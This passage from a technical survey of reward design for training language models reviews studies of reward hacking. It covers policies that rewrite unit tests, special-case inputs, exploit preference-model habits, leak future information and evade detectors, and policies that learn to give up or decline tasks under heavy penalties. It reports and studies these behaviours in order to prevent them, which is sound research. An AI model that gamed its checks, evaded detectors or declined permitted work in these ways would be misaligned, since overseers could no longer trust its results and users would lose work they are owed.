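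The experimenters also varied the penalties, multiplying the negative terms in each score, such as the confiscated miles, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger factors delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed the share of loopholes found, and the policy still found most of them at a factor of 20. This is probably because the penalties apply only to plans that break the stated conditions, so a plan that stays within them loses nothing. The results suggest that raising existing penalties does little to prevent behaviour those penalties do not cover, but they do not show how well a penalty aimed at one loophole would work.

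Longer training changed the loopholes in a way that resembles avoiding a detector. When five simulations ran for 100 iterations instead of 10, scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing. Later plans often reused an earlier mechanism, reworded to fit the patches better. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, the patches had blocked a visible way of scoring but left the underlying mechanism in place.

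The drug-patent run also followed real history for a while. Its first patch limited how often a brand-name company could trigger an automatic 30-month delay for a generic rival, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches restricted payments to rivals for staying out of the market, which the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. They then restricted minor reformulations that extend protection, which Congress has discussed but not banned. Liu and colleagues call this a tendency rather than a guarantee.

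These results come from a simulation in which a language model determined both what each plan would achieve and which known loophole it matched. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 matches and accepted about 90 percent of the model's readings of the plans' actions, so the model was fairly reliable at both tasks. Neither check shows that the plans would work on a real airline or patent office.

SocioHack also does not isolate the effect of the patches. A patched plan earns nothing, so any later success must differ from it, at least in wording. The experiment would therefore produce a sequence of loopholes even if each were independent of the last. Unlike ordinary training, it also rewards beating the best score so far, which encourages new strategies.

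### Another bias in the same preference model

With a preference model, the designer often can't list the weaknesses in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let a language model discover them while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

$$R=R_{\text{pref}}-\lambda\,(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_n)$$

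$R_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference model's score for the answer. The list of penalties changes during training, and $n is the number currently in force. Each $h_j$ is 1 if a judge model finds behaviour $j$ in the answer and 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 0.5 throughout.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for faults that the preference model seems to reward and describes each as a rule that the judge can check on a single answer. At most one new rule joins the list each time, after another check for duplicates. A rule leaves the list when none of the sampled answers breaks it.

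The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. They used a separate benchmark for each task as the held-out measure.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6), preference model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
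| Stories (0 to 100), preference model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the preference model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. About 60 percent of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize slowed the decline but did not quite eliminate it, since both final scores are below the best ones.

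One language model, GLM 5.2, both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. On the counselling task, two other models graded the same conversations, and both found an advantage at least as large. The largest gain was in how natural and unformulaic the responses were, which is close to what the penalties target, but the other four measures of counselling quality improved too.

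Over the counselling run, Dynalize found 20 behaviours to penalise, and dropped the penalties for some of the rarer ones once they disappeared. The first was telling patients what they have realised before they have said so, and later ones included stacked questions, menus of options and heavy use of dashes. The preference model rewarded these habits even without penalties, which suggests that penalising the earlier ones didn't cause the later ones. At the end of training without penalties, over 90 percent of replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours, and the average reply showed more than four, against fewer than two with Dynalize. The penalties may have influenced which habits grew next, but this experiment can't separate that effect from habits the policy would have developed anyway.

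The penalties added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 are hard to tell apart because they are all for explanations that the patient did not ask for. Either the policy kept developing new ways to lecture, or the model that proposes penalties kept describing one habit in different words and the check for duplicates missed it. A penalty for overly long stories was added at step 25 and again at step 45, which suggests that the habit returned after the first penalty lapsed.

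In the most telling test, Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the preference model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs of answers from the counselling run. Each pair matched a high-scoring answer that had none of the penalised behaviours with an answer to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new preference model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.6 percent, almost the same as the original model's 78.5 percent.

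A policy trained only on the new model followed the old pattern, with the benchmark score rising at first and then falling while the reward kept rising. Dynalize again did better, and the penalties it found were mostly different from the first set, so repairing the known biases had left others for the policy to use. The two preference models differ only in the added examples, which makes this the closest the study comes to isolating a fix as the cause.

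Even so, "mostly different" describes two lists that a language model wrote, and the lists might have differed somewhat even if the preference model had not changed. The team's method of choosing the new pairs may also have limited the repair. Each preferred answer had to score in the top quarter under the old preference model, so the new examples could still favor any bias that was not yet on the list.

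Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new weaknesses in any preference model, and that it is better to discover penalties during training, which also avoids retraining the preference model and restarting the policy. Their method has limits, some of which they state. It can only react to a habit once it appears in several answers, it has been tried on only one task at a time, and the judge has to read every answer. The runs were also short, so they give little indication of whether a policy would eventually learn to get around the judge.

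Longer conversations did not remove the problem either. In another test, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the preference model was given the earlier ones. The designers hoped that the preference model would give lower scores to replies that repeated an opening. Without the extra penalties, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits returned, including the stacked questions.

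### Doing less

Sometimes the system does nothing instead. In the *RLVP* experiments behind the inaction trap, policies trained on a penalty alone solved nothing, while the versions without a penalty continued to make progress. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the collapse, though results at larger scales varied so much that the paper reports the pattern but not its exact size.

The danger is not confined to rewards that omit the task score. For a reward $R=O+\beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the score for the outcome and Φ is a score for the steps taken, the spread of rewards within a group is

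$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}(O)+\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

If every rollout in the group fails, they all get the same outcome score. The first and last terms are then zero, so the policy can learn only about the steps from that group. On hard tasks most groups are like this early in training, so even a reward with a good task score initially behaves as if it contained only penalties.

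Suppose four attempts at the repair job all fail. Two run a forbidden command and get −1, one works carefully and gets 0, and one gives up and also gets 0. Their GRPO advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so training encourages giving up as much as careful work. If the careful attempt instead earns 0.5 for a useful step that a program can check, such as running the tests before editing, its advantage rises to +1.35 and the advantage for giving up falls to +0.58. Training still encourages giving up in this group, but it encourages careful work more than twice as strongly.

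*RLVP* recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the right action. It also advises penalising specific actions and never a lack of progress, since a policy can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. The full method also shows the policy a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, because a credit has no effect on an action the policy never tries. It phases out the penalties and credits once the policy follows the rules.

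The method attaches each penalty or credit to the action that triggered it and puts the two kinds of score on a common scale before adding them. On system administration and customer service tasks, policies trained only on the outcome broke the rules in nearly every episode. Policies trained with the full method broke hardly any rules and still completed most tasks. A version without either the credit or the scripted examples did not reliably achieve both. This supports combining the credit with the examples, but does not show how much of the improvement came from the credit alone.

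A second test checked whether the policy was simply doing less. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained with the method broke 0.66 rules per episode, compared with 3.71 for outcome-only training, and took about 13 productive actions instead of 4. It solved about 10 percent of the tasks, compared with 12 percent for outcome-only training, a difference well within the variation between runs. So the model was not passive, but with so few successes, the test was unlikely to detect a loss of ability.

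Another reason for some caution about the evidence is that a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the authors directed and reviewed the work by voice. An independent replication would therefore be more valuable than usual.

### Shortcuts that the rules allow

A term meant to discourage waste can make a shortcut profitable. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to gain administrator access to test computers from an ordinary account. Success was worth +1 and failure −1. The team worried that a policy with this reward might succeed wastefully, so they tried a bonus for using few rounds, where a round is one response from the model and the commands it runs. On successful attempts only, the bonus was

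$$R_{\text{round}}=1-\frac{H}{20}$$

where $H$ is the round in which the policy gained access. An alternative bonus, worth at most 0.1, rewarded success in less computing time. The team trained a policy with each combination and tested it on computers set up differently from those in training.

| Bonus | Success at the best checkpoint (%) | Success after 1,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 83 |
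| Few rounds | 90 | 75 |
| Little computing time | 90 | 87 |
| Both | 87 | 79 |

The bonus for finishing in few rounds lowered the final success rate by 8 percentage points, from 83 to 75 percent without the time bonus and from 87 to 79 percent with it. Policies trained with this bonus often tried a familiar attack in the first round, before they had seen any sign that it would work. This is a shortcut, because it breaks no rule and does not tamper with the scoring. It saves rounds on a familiar computer but transfers poorly to new ones.

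An example with invented numbers shows why guessing can earn more reward than a careful method. If the careful method succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes ten rounds, its average reward with the bonus is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.25. A guess in round two earns 1.9 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, so guessing earns more on average if it succeeds at least 78 percent of the time. Without the bonus, guessing would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. With a bonus of the same form but a tenth of the size, the threshold would be about 88 percent.

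The experiment changed one term at a time, so it is better evidence of cause than a record of successive patches. But each figure comes from only 100 test attempts. Either 8-point difference is within normal sampling error, and the two together are only just outside it, without accounting for differences between training runs. All four policies, including the one without a bonus, also got worse after their best checkpoint. Those best checkpoints were nearly equal, so a designer who stopped training early would have lost almost no performance.

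The two bonuses also differ in size by a factor of ten, so the results do not show whether counting rounds is a bad measure of efficiency or the bonus was just too large.

Length penalties address the opposite shortcut, in which a policy gains reward by adding material. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, using any words. The scoring method treated synonyms as one answer, so repeating an emotion in other words did not lower the score, and each extra word was another chance to match the correct list. The model learned to give long lists of emotions.

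The team multiplied the accuracy reward by a factor that falls when the model's list is longer than the correct one. For $m$ words in the model's list and $n$ in the correct list, with $m>n$, the three versions were

$$P_1=\frac{1}{m-n+1}\qquad P_2=\frac{n}{m}\qquad P_3=\frac{\log n}{\log m}$$

Lian and colleagues tested three versions of a penalty for lists that are too long. If the correct list has three words and the model gives six, the model keeps 25 percent of its accuracy reward under the strictest version, 50 percent under the middle one and 61 percent under the mildest. All three versions stopped the long lists. The benchmark score was 68.39 without a penalty, 67.60 with the strictest version, 67.79 with the middle one and 68.05 with the mildest. The strictest also led to what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation, so they prefer the other two.

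Even the small drop in score may not be a real loss. The benchmark uses the same scoring method that had rewarded long lists, so some of the unpenalised model's score presumably came from extra words that scored by luck. This is one of the clearer successes for a penalty, because the comparison changes only the penalty, the shortcut goes away, and Lian and colleagues report no new one.

The mildest formula becomes the harshest when the correct list contains a single emotion. In that case, $\log n$ is zero, so a second word removes the whole accuracy reward, while the other two versions leave half of it. The model would therefore do best to name only one emotion whenever only one is likely to be correct.

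Adding further rewards helped less than adding a penalty. Lian and colleagues tested rewards for five things: the right format, accurate final answers, accurate emotions in the reasoning, agreement between reasoning and answer, and reasoning that fits the video. When each reward was used alone, only the two accuracy rewards improved on the model's performance before reinforcement learning. Combining accuracy with format worked better still, but using all five together lowered performance.

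Lian and colleagues attribute this to interference, with each reward weakening the effect of the others. The individual results suggest a simpler contributing cause. The reward for fitting the video depends on another model's comparisons, which may be unreliable, and the model had already learned to follow the format and make its answer agree with its reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Their account gives no indication that the model exploited any of the added rewards. Extra reward terms can reduce performance just by adding noise to the ranking of rollouts, without giving the policy anything new to exploit.

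## Which ways of combining reward terms cause the fewest side effects?

Removing an exploit from the environment usually causes the fewest side effects. If that isn't possible, a veto, which cancels positive reward when a detector fires, is safer than a subtracted penalty because it never gives an agent more reward for giving up than for trying. Neither a veto nor a penalty reliably stops a shortcut that the detector usually misses. The designs in this section differ mainly in which behaviours they encourage.

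### What a veto changes

In the repair job, a rollout either passes the tests or fails them, and the detector either flags it or does not.

| Rollout | Reward with penalty weight λ | Reward with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, no flag | 1 | 1 |
| Passes, flag | 1 − λ | 0 |
| Fails, no flag | 0 | 0 |
| Fails, flag | −λ | 0 |

Over-avoidance comes from the two rows with flags. When an honest attempt is wrongly flagged, a penalty can push its score below the score for declining the task, while a veto can at worst make the two scores equal.

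If flags fall equally often on passing and failing rollouts, a behaviour with task reward $\bar S$ and flag chance $p$ has an expected reward of $\bar S(1-p)$ under a veto. Among the four behaviours, honest work scores 0.285, special-casing 0.72, test editing 0.05 and declining 0. Honest work stays above declining at any false positive rate short of 100 percent. But special-casing remains the optimum until the detector catches a share $d$ of it with

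$$0.90\,(1-d)<0.285\quad\Rightarrow\quad d>0.683$$

The detector catches only 20 percent of special-casing. A penalty weight between 4 and 6 makes honest work score highest even with that detector, so the veto is safer than the penalty but weaker. How much weaker it is depends on how often honest attempts succeed. If they succeed 80 percent of the time, honest work scores 0.76 and the veto works with the existing detector. If they succeed 20 percent of the time, the veto works only if the detector catches 79 percent of special-casing.

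A veto also prevents what happened with Jiang and colleagues' policy at a penalty weight of 1, where a detected cheat kept a small reward and GRPO magnified it into a full positive advantage. A vetoed cheat gets zero reward, the same as an honest failure, so if every other rollout in the group fails, training neither reinforces nor discourages the cheat.

### A veto in image generation

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, compared a veto with an added term in the training of FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters. After a first round of training against a preference model, the team examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The policy inserted garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. The team wrote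 a detector for each and applied

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the preference score, rescaled so that the batch average is zero, and $v$ is 1 if any relevant detector fires and 0 otherwise. If an image is flagged, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same.

The team chose this form so that images would not be rewarded just for being clean. The veto ignores images with below-average preference scores, so a poor image gains nothing by leaving out garbled text. Under an added term, it would gain as much as a good image, and the policy could raise its reward with dull but clean images. Replacing a bonus for clean images with a penalty for flagged ones would not solve this under GRPO-style training, because the two produce the same reward differences within a group. Even with the veto, the policy still benefits from evading the detector on a good image, because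 the image keeps its preference score.

A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared each trained model's images with the untrained model's on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the trained models' win rates with two preference models, the public PickScore and one the team trained on about 5 million votes.

| How the detectors enter the reward | Team's preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.642 | 0.581 |
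| As another added term | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| As a veto on every prompt | 0.559 | 0.570 |
| As a veto only where the behaviour would be a fault | 0.635 | 0.571 |

Adding the detectors as another term removed most of the benefit of training, and with PickScore it left the model worse than before training. The veto avoided that harm, but it did not beat the reward without detectors. The veto also scored higher than the added term with both preference models when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The win rates don't measure how often either exploit remained, though the share of wins that came from clean text rose from 3 to 9 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, and the team picked the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts used for the figures.

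The last two rows of the table concern false positives. A photorealism detector should not fire when the prompt asks for a photograph, so a language model decided in advance which detectors applied to each prompt. This helped a lot with the team's preference model but hardly at all with PickScore.

The team found the same problem with a reward for leaving out unrequested content. When the reward applied to every prompt, the model over-avoided such content, and one image's background became plain white. Applying the reward only to prompts that call for strict adherence raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642 with the team's preference model and from 0.520 to 0.581 with PickScore.

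### Bonuses that only right answers can earn

A designer can also attach the condition to correctness. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward included an answer score $F$, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer. To this score, the reward added a bonus for basing the answer on the retrieved text and penalties for searching too often, repeating queries and making malformed tool calls.

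Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers fell from about 26.8 to 19.9 percent, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were running out of room and doubled the maximum length, but the collapse returned at step 1,416. The fix was to change how the terms combined:

$$R=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,E,\qquad \sigma(F)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

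$E$ is the sum of the bonuses and penalties. Its multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F$ is 1, so looking well researched no longer adds points to a wrong answer. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

This smooth gate is more useful than a hard switch because it gives partly right answers partial credit for good habits. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't help in GRPO, which never differentiates the reward.

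The gate has the side effect of removing penalties from wrong answers, because $E$ also contains the penalties. Twenty pointless searches before a wrong answer don't lower the score. If the penalties add up to more than about 1.37, a perfect answer scores below a wrong one. Verma later advises always applying penalties for malformed, unsafe or repeated actions and gating only extras such as efficiency, which largely deals with this. According to the book, if nearly all answers are wrong, the gate also stays shut and the model learns nothing from the extras.

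Verma then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered, and is candid about how far each run got.

| Change to the reward | Reported result | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score alone | Collapsed, with excessive searching | Stopped near step 600 |
| All terms, no gate | Survived but got worse | Finished |
| All terms, constant gate | Worst of the structural changes | Finished |
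| Gate, no grounding bonus | Grounding "appears essential" | Ran out of memory near step 618 |
| Gate, no search penalty | Too early to tell | Paused near step 250 |
| Gate, no penalty for repeated queries | None | Not yet started |

The collapse on the answer score alone suggests that removing every added term is not always safe. According to Verma, the extra terms help because they can still rank rollouts whose answers tie, which preserves a learning signal. With the gate in place, this can only work in groups where the answers are at least partly right.

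These results are closer to anecdotes than to measurements. Two evaluations of the same agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma has not explained the difference. That gap is larger than the drop in accuracy that first revealed the hacking. Verma calculates that confirming a 5-point difference between two designs would take 16 runs of each, but the ablations appear to be single runs.

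Ban and colleagues and Verma also disagree about whether to rescale every term to the same spread before adding them. Verma found that rescaling did worse because correctness then counted no more than avoiding repeated queries. Ban and colleagues rescale their three main terms, weight them equally and get good results. The difference in tasks may explain this, since correctness ought to dominate the reward for answering a question, but there is usually no right answer for a picture.

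### Letting the penalty weight adjust itself

Choosing λ is hard, so some designers set a limit on violations instead and let training find the weight. If the policy's flag rate is $p$ and the limit is $c$, the weight changes after each update by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(p-c)\bigr)$$

where η sets how fast it moves. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

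Among the four behaviours, a limit of 0.05 produces honest work, because the detector flags honest work at exactly that rate. The weight can then settle anywhere from 4 to 6. At a limit of 0.10, the policy with the highest task reward works honestly two thirds of the time and special-cases the rest. At 0.02, it works honestly 40 percent of the time and declines the rest. Instead of guessing the weight, the designer has to know the false positive rate on honest work, which can differ between tasks.

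No value of the limit helps on the hard version of the task, where honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time. With the limit at 0.05, the best policy declines three quarters of the tasks, special-cases the rest and makes no honest attempts. If the policy learns to evade the detector, the penalty also weakens just when the designer needs it, because a lower flag rate reduces the penalty's weight.

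### A gate that no gain is supposed to outweigh

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, object to such constraints because, at any finite weight, a large enough gain in task reward can outweigh a violation. Their own method removes this trade-off. Their objection is theoretical, and they do not train a constrained policy for comparison.

The task is to predict past events, such as court rulings, using only what people knew before a cutoff date. A model that remembers the outcome can cheat by citing later information. For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, each with a list of dated claims. If any answer in the group contains a claim from after the cutoff, the whole group is scored on leakage and nobody gets credit for a good prediction:

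$$r_{\text{leak}}=e^{-0.5\,n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of leaked claims, so a clean answer gets 1.0 and an answer with one leak gets 0.61. The reward depends on the prediction only when every answer in the group is clean.

Zhang and Stadie claim that no finite gain in prediction can make leakage worthwhile. Better predictions earn reward only if every answer in the group is clean. If each answer leaks with probability $q$, a group of $G$ answers is clean with probability $(1-q)^G$. The proof lets $G$ grow without limit, which drives this probability to zero, but real groups are small. With eight answers and a leak rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups are still clean, so a policy that leaks occasionally keeps most of its prediction reward.

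The method is probably protected because GRPO mainly compares answers within a group, where an answer with a leak always scores below a clean one, however good its prediction. A supporting argument depends on clean groups earning more on average than leaking ones, which seems not to hold in the reported results. A group of eight with a single leaked claim averages 0.95, while the trained models' prediction scores averaged between 0.63 and 0.80.

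Both arguments depend on the verifier detecting the leak. The verifier, another language model, corrects implausible dates, but a claim with no date counts as clean. The proof that leakage shrinks towards zero also requires technical conditions on how smoothly leakage changes as the model changes.

Across three tasks and two models, training reduced leakage from 2–13 percent of claims to 0.6–3.7 percent. The drop is large, but some leakage remained despite the hard constraint. Prediction scores rose in five of the six combinations of task and model. In the sixth, the untrained model scored higher, but 12.7 percent of its claims had leakage, which may have inflated its score.

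Under such a strict gate, false positives do a lot of damage. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of honest rollouts, as in the repair job, a third of groups of eight honest rollouts lose their task reward. The gate can also encourage answers that say little, since an answer with no claims cannot leak. Zhang and Stadie therefore give clean answers a small bonus for citing plenty of evidence, and reduce the prediction reward when the evidence is thin or the reasoning is short.

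The team learned this from earlier versions, the first of which added the leakage and prediction rewards together. Within 50 steps, the share of evidence that the model used in its reasoning fell from 88 to 53 percent, as it padded its lists with vague claims carrying safe dates. The next version introduced the gate and stabilised that share, but a run on another model broke down from step 35, partly because the penalty for malformed answers had grown to between 11 and 99 times the size of the positive signal. The team then capped that penalty. This history is only weak evidence for the gate, because each version changed several things at once.

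### Discounting what the policy learns from a suspicious rollout

*From Rebound to Remedy* calls its method Advantage Modification, but the method changes the reward just before GRPO computes the advantages. The policies worked on programming problems and could rewrite the test function. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests.

To spot cheating without examples of it, the experimenters wrote pairs of everyday sentences in which one takes a shortcut and the other does not. The average difference between the model's activations on the two gave them a "shortcut direction". A rollout's score $z$ measures how far its activations lie along that direction, relative to the rest of its group. (The published description takes the activations from the end of the prompt, where they would be the same for the whole group, so the experimenters presumably used the response.)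 They compared two ways of applying the score when $z$ is positive:

$$r'=r-\alpha z\qquad\text{or}\qquad r'=r\,\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr)$$

Rollouts with a negative $z$ keep their reward unchanged so that, as with the veto, the policy isn't rewarded for lowering its detector score. The table shows both formulas for a rollout with $z=1$ at $\alpha=2$, the strength used in the main experiments.

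| Rollout | Original reward | Subtracted | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.62 |
| Compiles but fails | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.23 |
| Does not compile | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The multiplied version did much better than the subtracted one. Across four models, test rewriting fell from 75–100 percent of attempts to 15–25 percent with the multiplied version and 44–65 percent with the subtracted one. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, solved 12.0 percent of the problems after training with the multiplied version, 4.2 percent with the subtracted one and 1.2 percent with neither.

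The paper's explanation is that multiplication concentrates the loss on cheats with high rewards and mostly spares failed attempts, as a veto does. The arithmetic suggests that the comparison also partly reflects a stronger penalty on cheats under multiplication. At $z=1$, a cheat still earns 1.5 under subtraction, more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails, while under multiplication its reward is negative. When the experimenters halved α to 1, the same cheat kept a reward of 0.94 under multiplication, and rewriting stayed at 84 percent.

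Scoring rollouts against their own group also produces false positives, because some rollouts score above average even when none involve cheating. At $\alpha=2$, a correct solution that scores barely above average loses all its reward under multiplication but almost none under subtraction. Yet for policies that couldn't rewrite the tests, Phi-4-mini's success rate barely changed with multiplication (15.2 to 15.0 percent) and fell to 12.7 percent with subtraction, differences the paper attributes to sampling.

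### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The designs so far trust the task reward unless something goes visibly wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead assume that the true reward could be any function that has correlation $r$ with the training reward, measured on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. They look for the policy whose score is highest under the worst of these functions. When each reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, that worst score is

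$$rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}$$

$P$ is the new policy's average training reward. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how differently the new policy spreads its time over situations and actions from the reference policy. Suppose $r$ is 0.6 and a new policy raises the training reward by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the new policy's worst score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the method ranks it below the reference policy, which scores 0. If $\chi^2$ is 1.25 for the same reward, the worst score is +0.2.

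Liu and colleagues prove that the new policy improves on the reference policy's true reward by at least this amount, under two assumptions. First, the true reward must be one of the functions considered, so the designer has to choose $r$ well. Second, the new policy must never do anything that the reference policy never does, because nothing limits how bad the true reward could be for such behavior.

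Penalizing departures from the reference policy blocks exploits that the reference policy never tries, without a detector or a list of attacks, but it blocks untried good ideas too. If the reference policy already special-cases inputs, the new policy can do more of it at low risk, and nothing in the formula distinguishes special-casing from legitimate solutions. The likely side effect is therefore a policy that stays close to its old habits.

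In five test environments, the method had better worst-case scores than an earlier one that penalised distance from the reference policy, as expected from training for the worst case. Its average reward was also higher and less variable over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. In a variant for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the designer can see which weights would hurt the policy most.

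### Removing the exploit from the environment

All these designs leave the exploit available and try to remove the incentive to use it. A simpler way to handle test editing is to make the tests read-only, or to let the policy edit a copy but score its code with the original tests. This needs no detector or penalty weight, and because it never subtracts reward from an honest attempt, it can't make declining the task more attractive.

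*From Rebound to Remedy* gives a direct comparison, and notes that restricting permissions is generally simpler than its own method.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: problems solved (%) | Phi-4-mini: rewrites tests when able (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: rewrites tests when able (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests writable, no defence | 1.2 | 99.9 | 1.9 | 78.9 |
| Tests writable, multiplied discount | 12.0 | 24.9 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
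| Tests locked, no defence | 15.2 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

Locking the tests gave the best results on both measures. The experimenters gave every model write access when they measured rewriting, so the low rates in the last row come from models that could have cheated but mostly didn't. Wong and colleagues found that training with a penalty produced a model that programmed better than one trained with locked tests, but the penalty relied on an exact detector, which designers seldom have.

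A lock blocks only the exploits that the designer knows about, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models found another. Locks also don't prevent shortcuts. When test editing is removed from the four behaviours, special-casing earns the highest reward, 0.90, which is three times the reward for honest work. Jiang and colleagues' policy still took shortcuts with the tests locked when it was urged to pass by any means.

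Locking the tests makes legitimate fixes fail when they need to change a test. When a judge or preference model assigns the score, there is often no permission to revoke, because the policy influences the score through its answer. The closest equivalent to a lock is then a better verifier, such as Helff and colleagues' renaming check.

The sensible first step is to remove the exploits that the environment allows, and the second is to make the verifier better at rejecting shortcuts. A veto can then block known exploits and shortcuts that remain, except where honest work would trigger it. A subtracted penalty makes sense when the detector rarely flags honest work and the policy succeeds often enough that attempting the task still has a higher expected reward than not attempting it.

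### The designs compared

| Design | Side effect prevented | Side effect left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted penalty | None by itself | Over-avoidance if too heavy, displacement if too light | Several controlled experiments, mostly on known exploits |
| Veto | Giving up because of false flags | Shortcuts the detector misses, evasion of the detector | Ban and colleagues: one run per design, two preference models |
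| Bonuses gated on correctness | Collecting bonuses with wrong answers | Free waste on wrong answers, no guidance when nearly all fail | Verma: apparently single runs, some unfinished |
| Constraint with adaptive weight | A badly guessed fixed weight | Part-time shortcuts or declining if the limit is wrong | The invented example only |
| Group-wide gate | Buying violations with task reward | Thin answers, lost learning from false flags | Zhang and Stadie: six cases, no trained penalty for comparison beyond an early version |
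| Multiplied discount | Most of the loss on failed attempts | Lost reward for correct work that scores above its group's average | *From Rebound to Remedy*: four small models, one exploit |
| Worst-case optimisation | Drift into behaviour the reference policy never shows | Little improvement, old shortcuts kept | Liu and colleagues: a theorem and five environments |
| Exploit removed from the environment | False flags and the over-avoidance they cause | Shortcuts, unknown exploits, blocked honest edits | *From Rebound to Remedy*: two small models |

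## How can a composite reward be audited before training?

Before training, a designer can score a varied list of behaviours, compare the resulting ranking with the intended one, and calculate how far each weight can move before a different behaviour scores highest. In the repair job, comparing the rankings exposes special-casing if the designer listed it. Reading the untrained policy's highest-scoring rollouts and solving a small version of the task exactly can reveal behaviours that nobody listed. Any patch to the reward can change the results, so the designer has to repeat the audit after each one.

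### Why not train a policy and look at it?

Most designers train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this process can reject a good reward because the algorithm failed to optimise it, or accept a bad one because its flaws don't matter in the test environment. Suppose the designer prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The trained policy still goes to A, so the mistake shows only where A is out of reach.

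Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how much the result depends on the algorithm. They used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

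The experimenters trained a simple learning algorithm on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents fed themselves. When they changed the algorithm's learning rate or discount, the new rankings had rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the original. Rankings of 107 rewards under four different algorithms had correlations of −0.08 to 0.25 with one another. One reward led to about 232,000 well-fed steps with one algorithm and only 107 such steps with another.

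They also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of those 22 had passed over a reward that worked much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. All of this comes from one toy task, but a policy that behaves well after training is weak evidence that the reward is right.

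### Step 1: List behaviours of every kind

The list of behaviours should include correct work, honest failure, known exploits, shortcuts that the rules allow, minimal effort and declining the task. It needs more than exploits because a penalty can push the policy towards any of the other behaviours. For the repair job, minimal effort might be a cosmetic edit with a confident message. The designer needs several real rollouts of each behaviour, because the only way to measure how often a detector flags a behaviour is to run the detector on them.

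Some rollouts can come from older models or from people. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) used rollouts from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so that the behaviours would vary. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) suggests taking a rollout with a known fault and changing it as little as possible to remove the fault. If the faulty version scores higher than the corrected one, the reward probably has a loophole.

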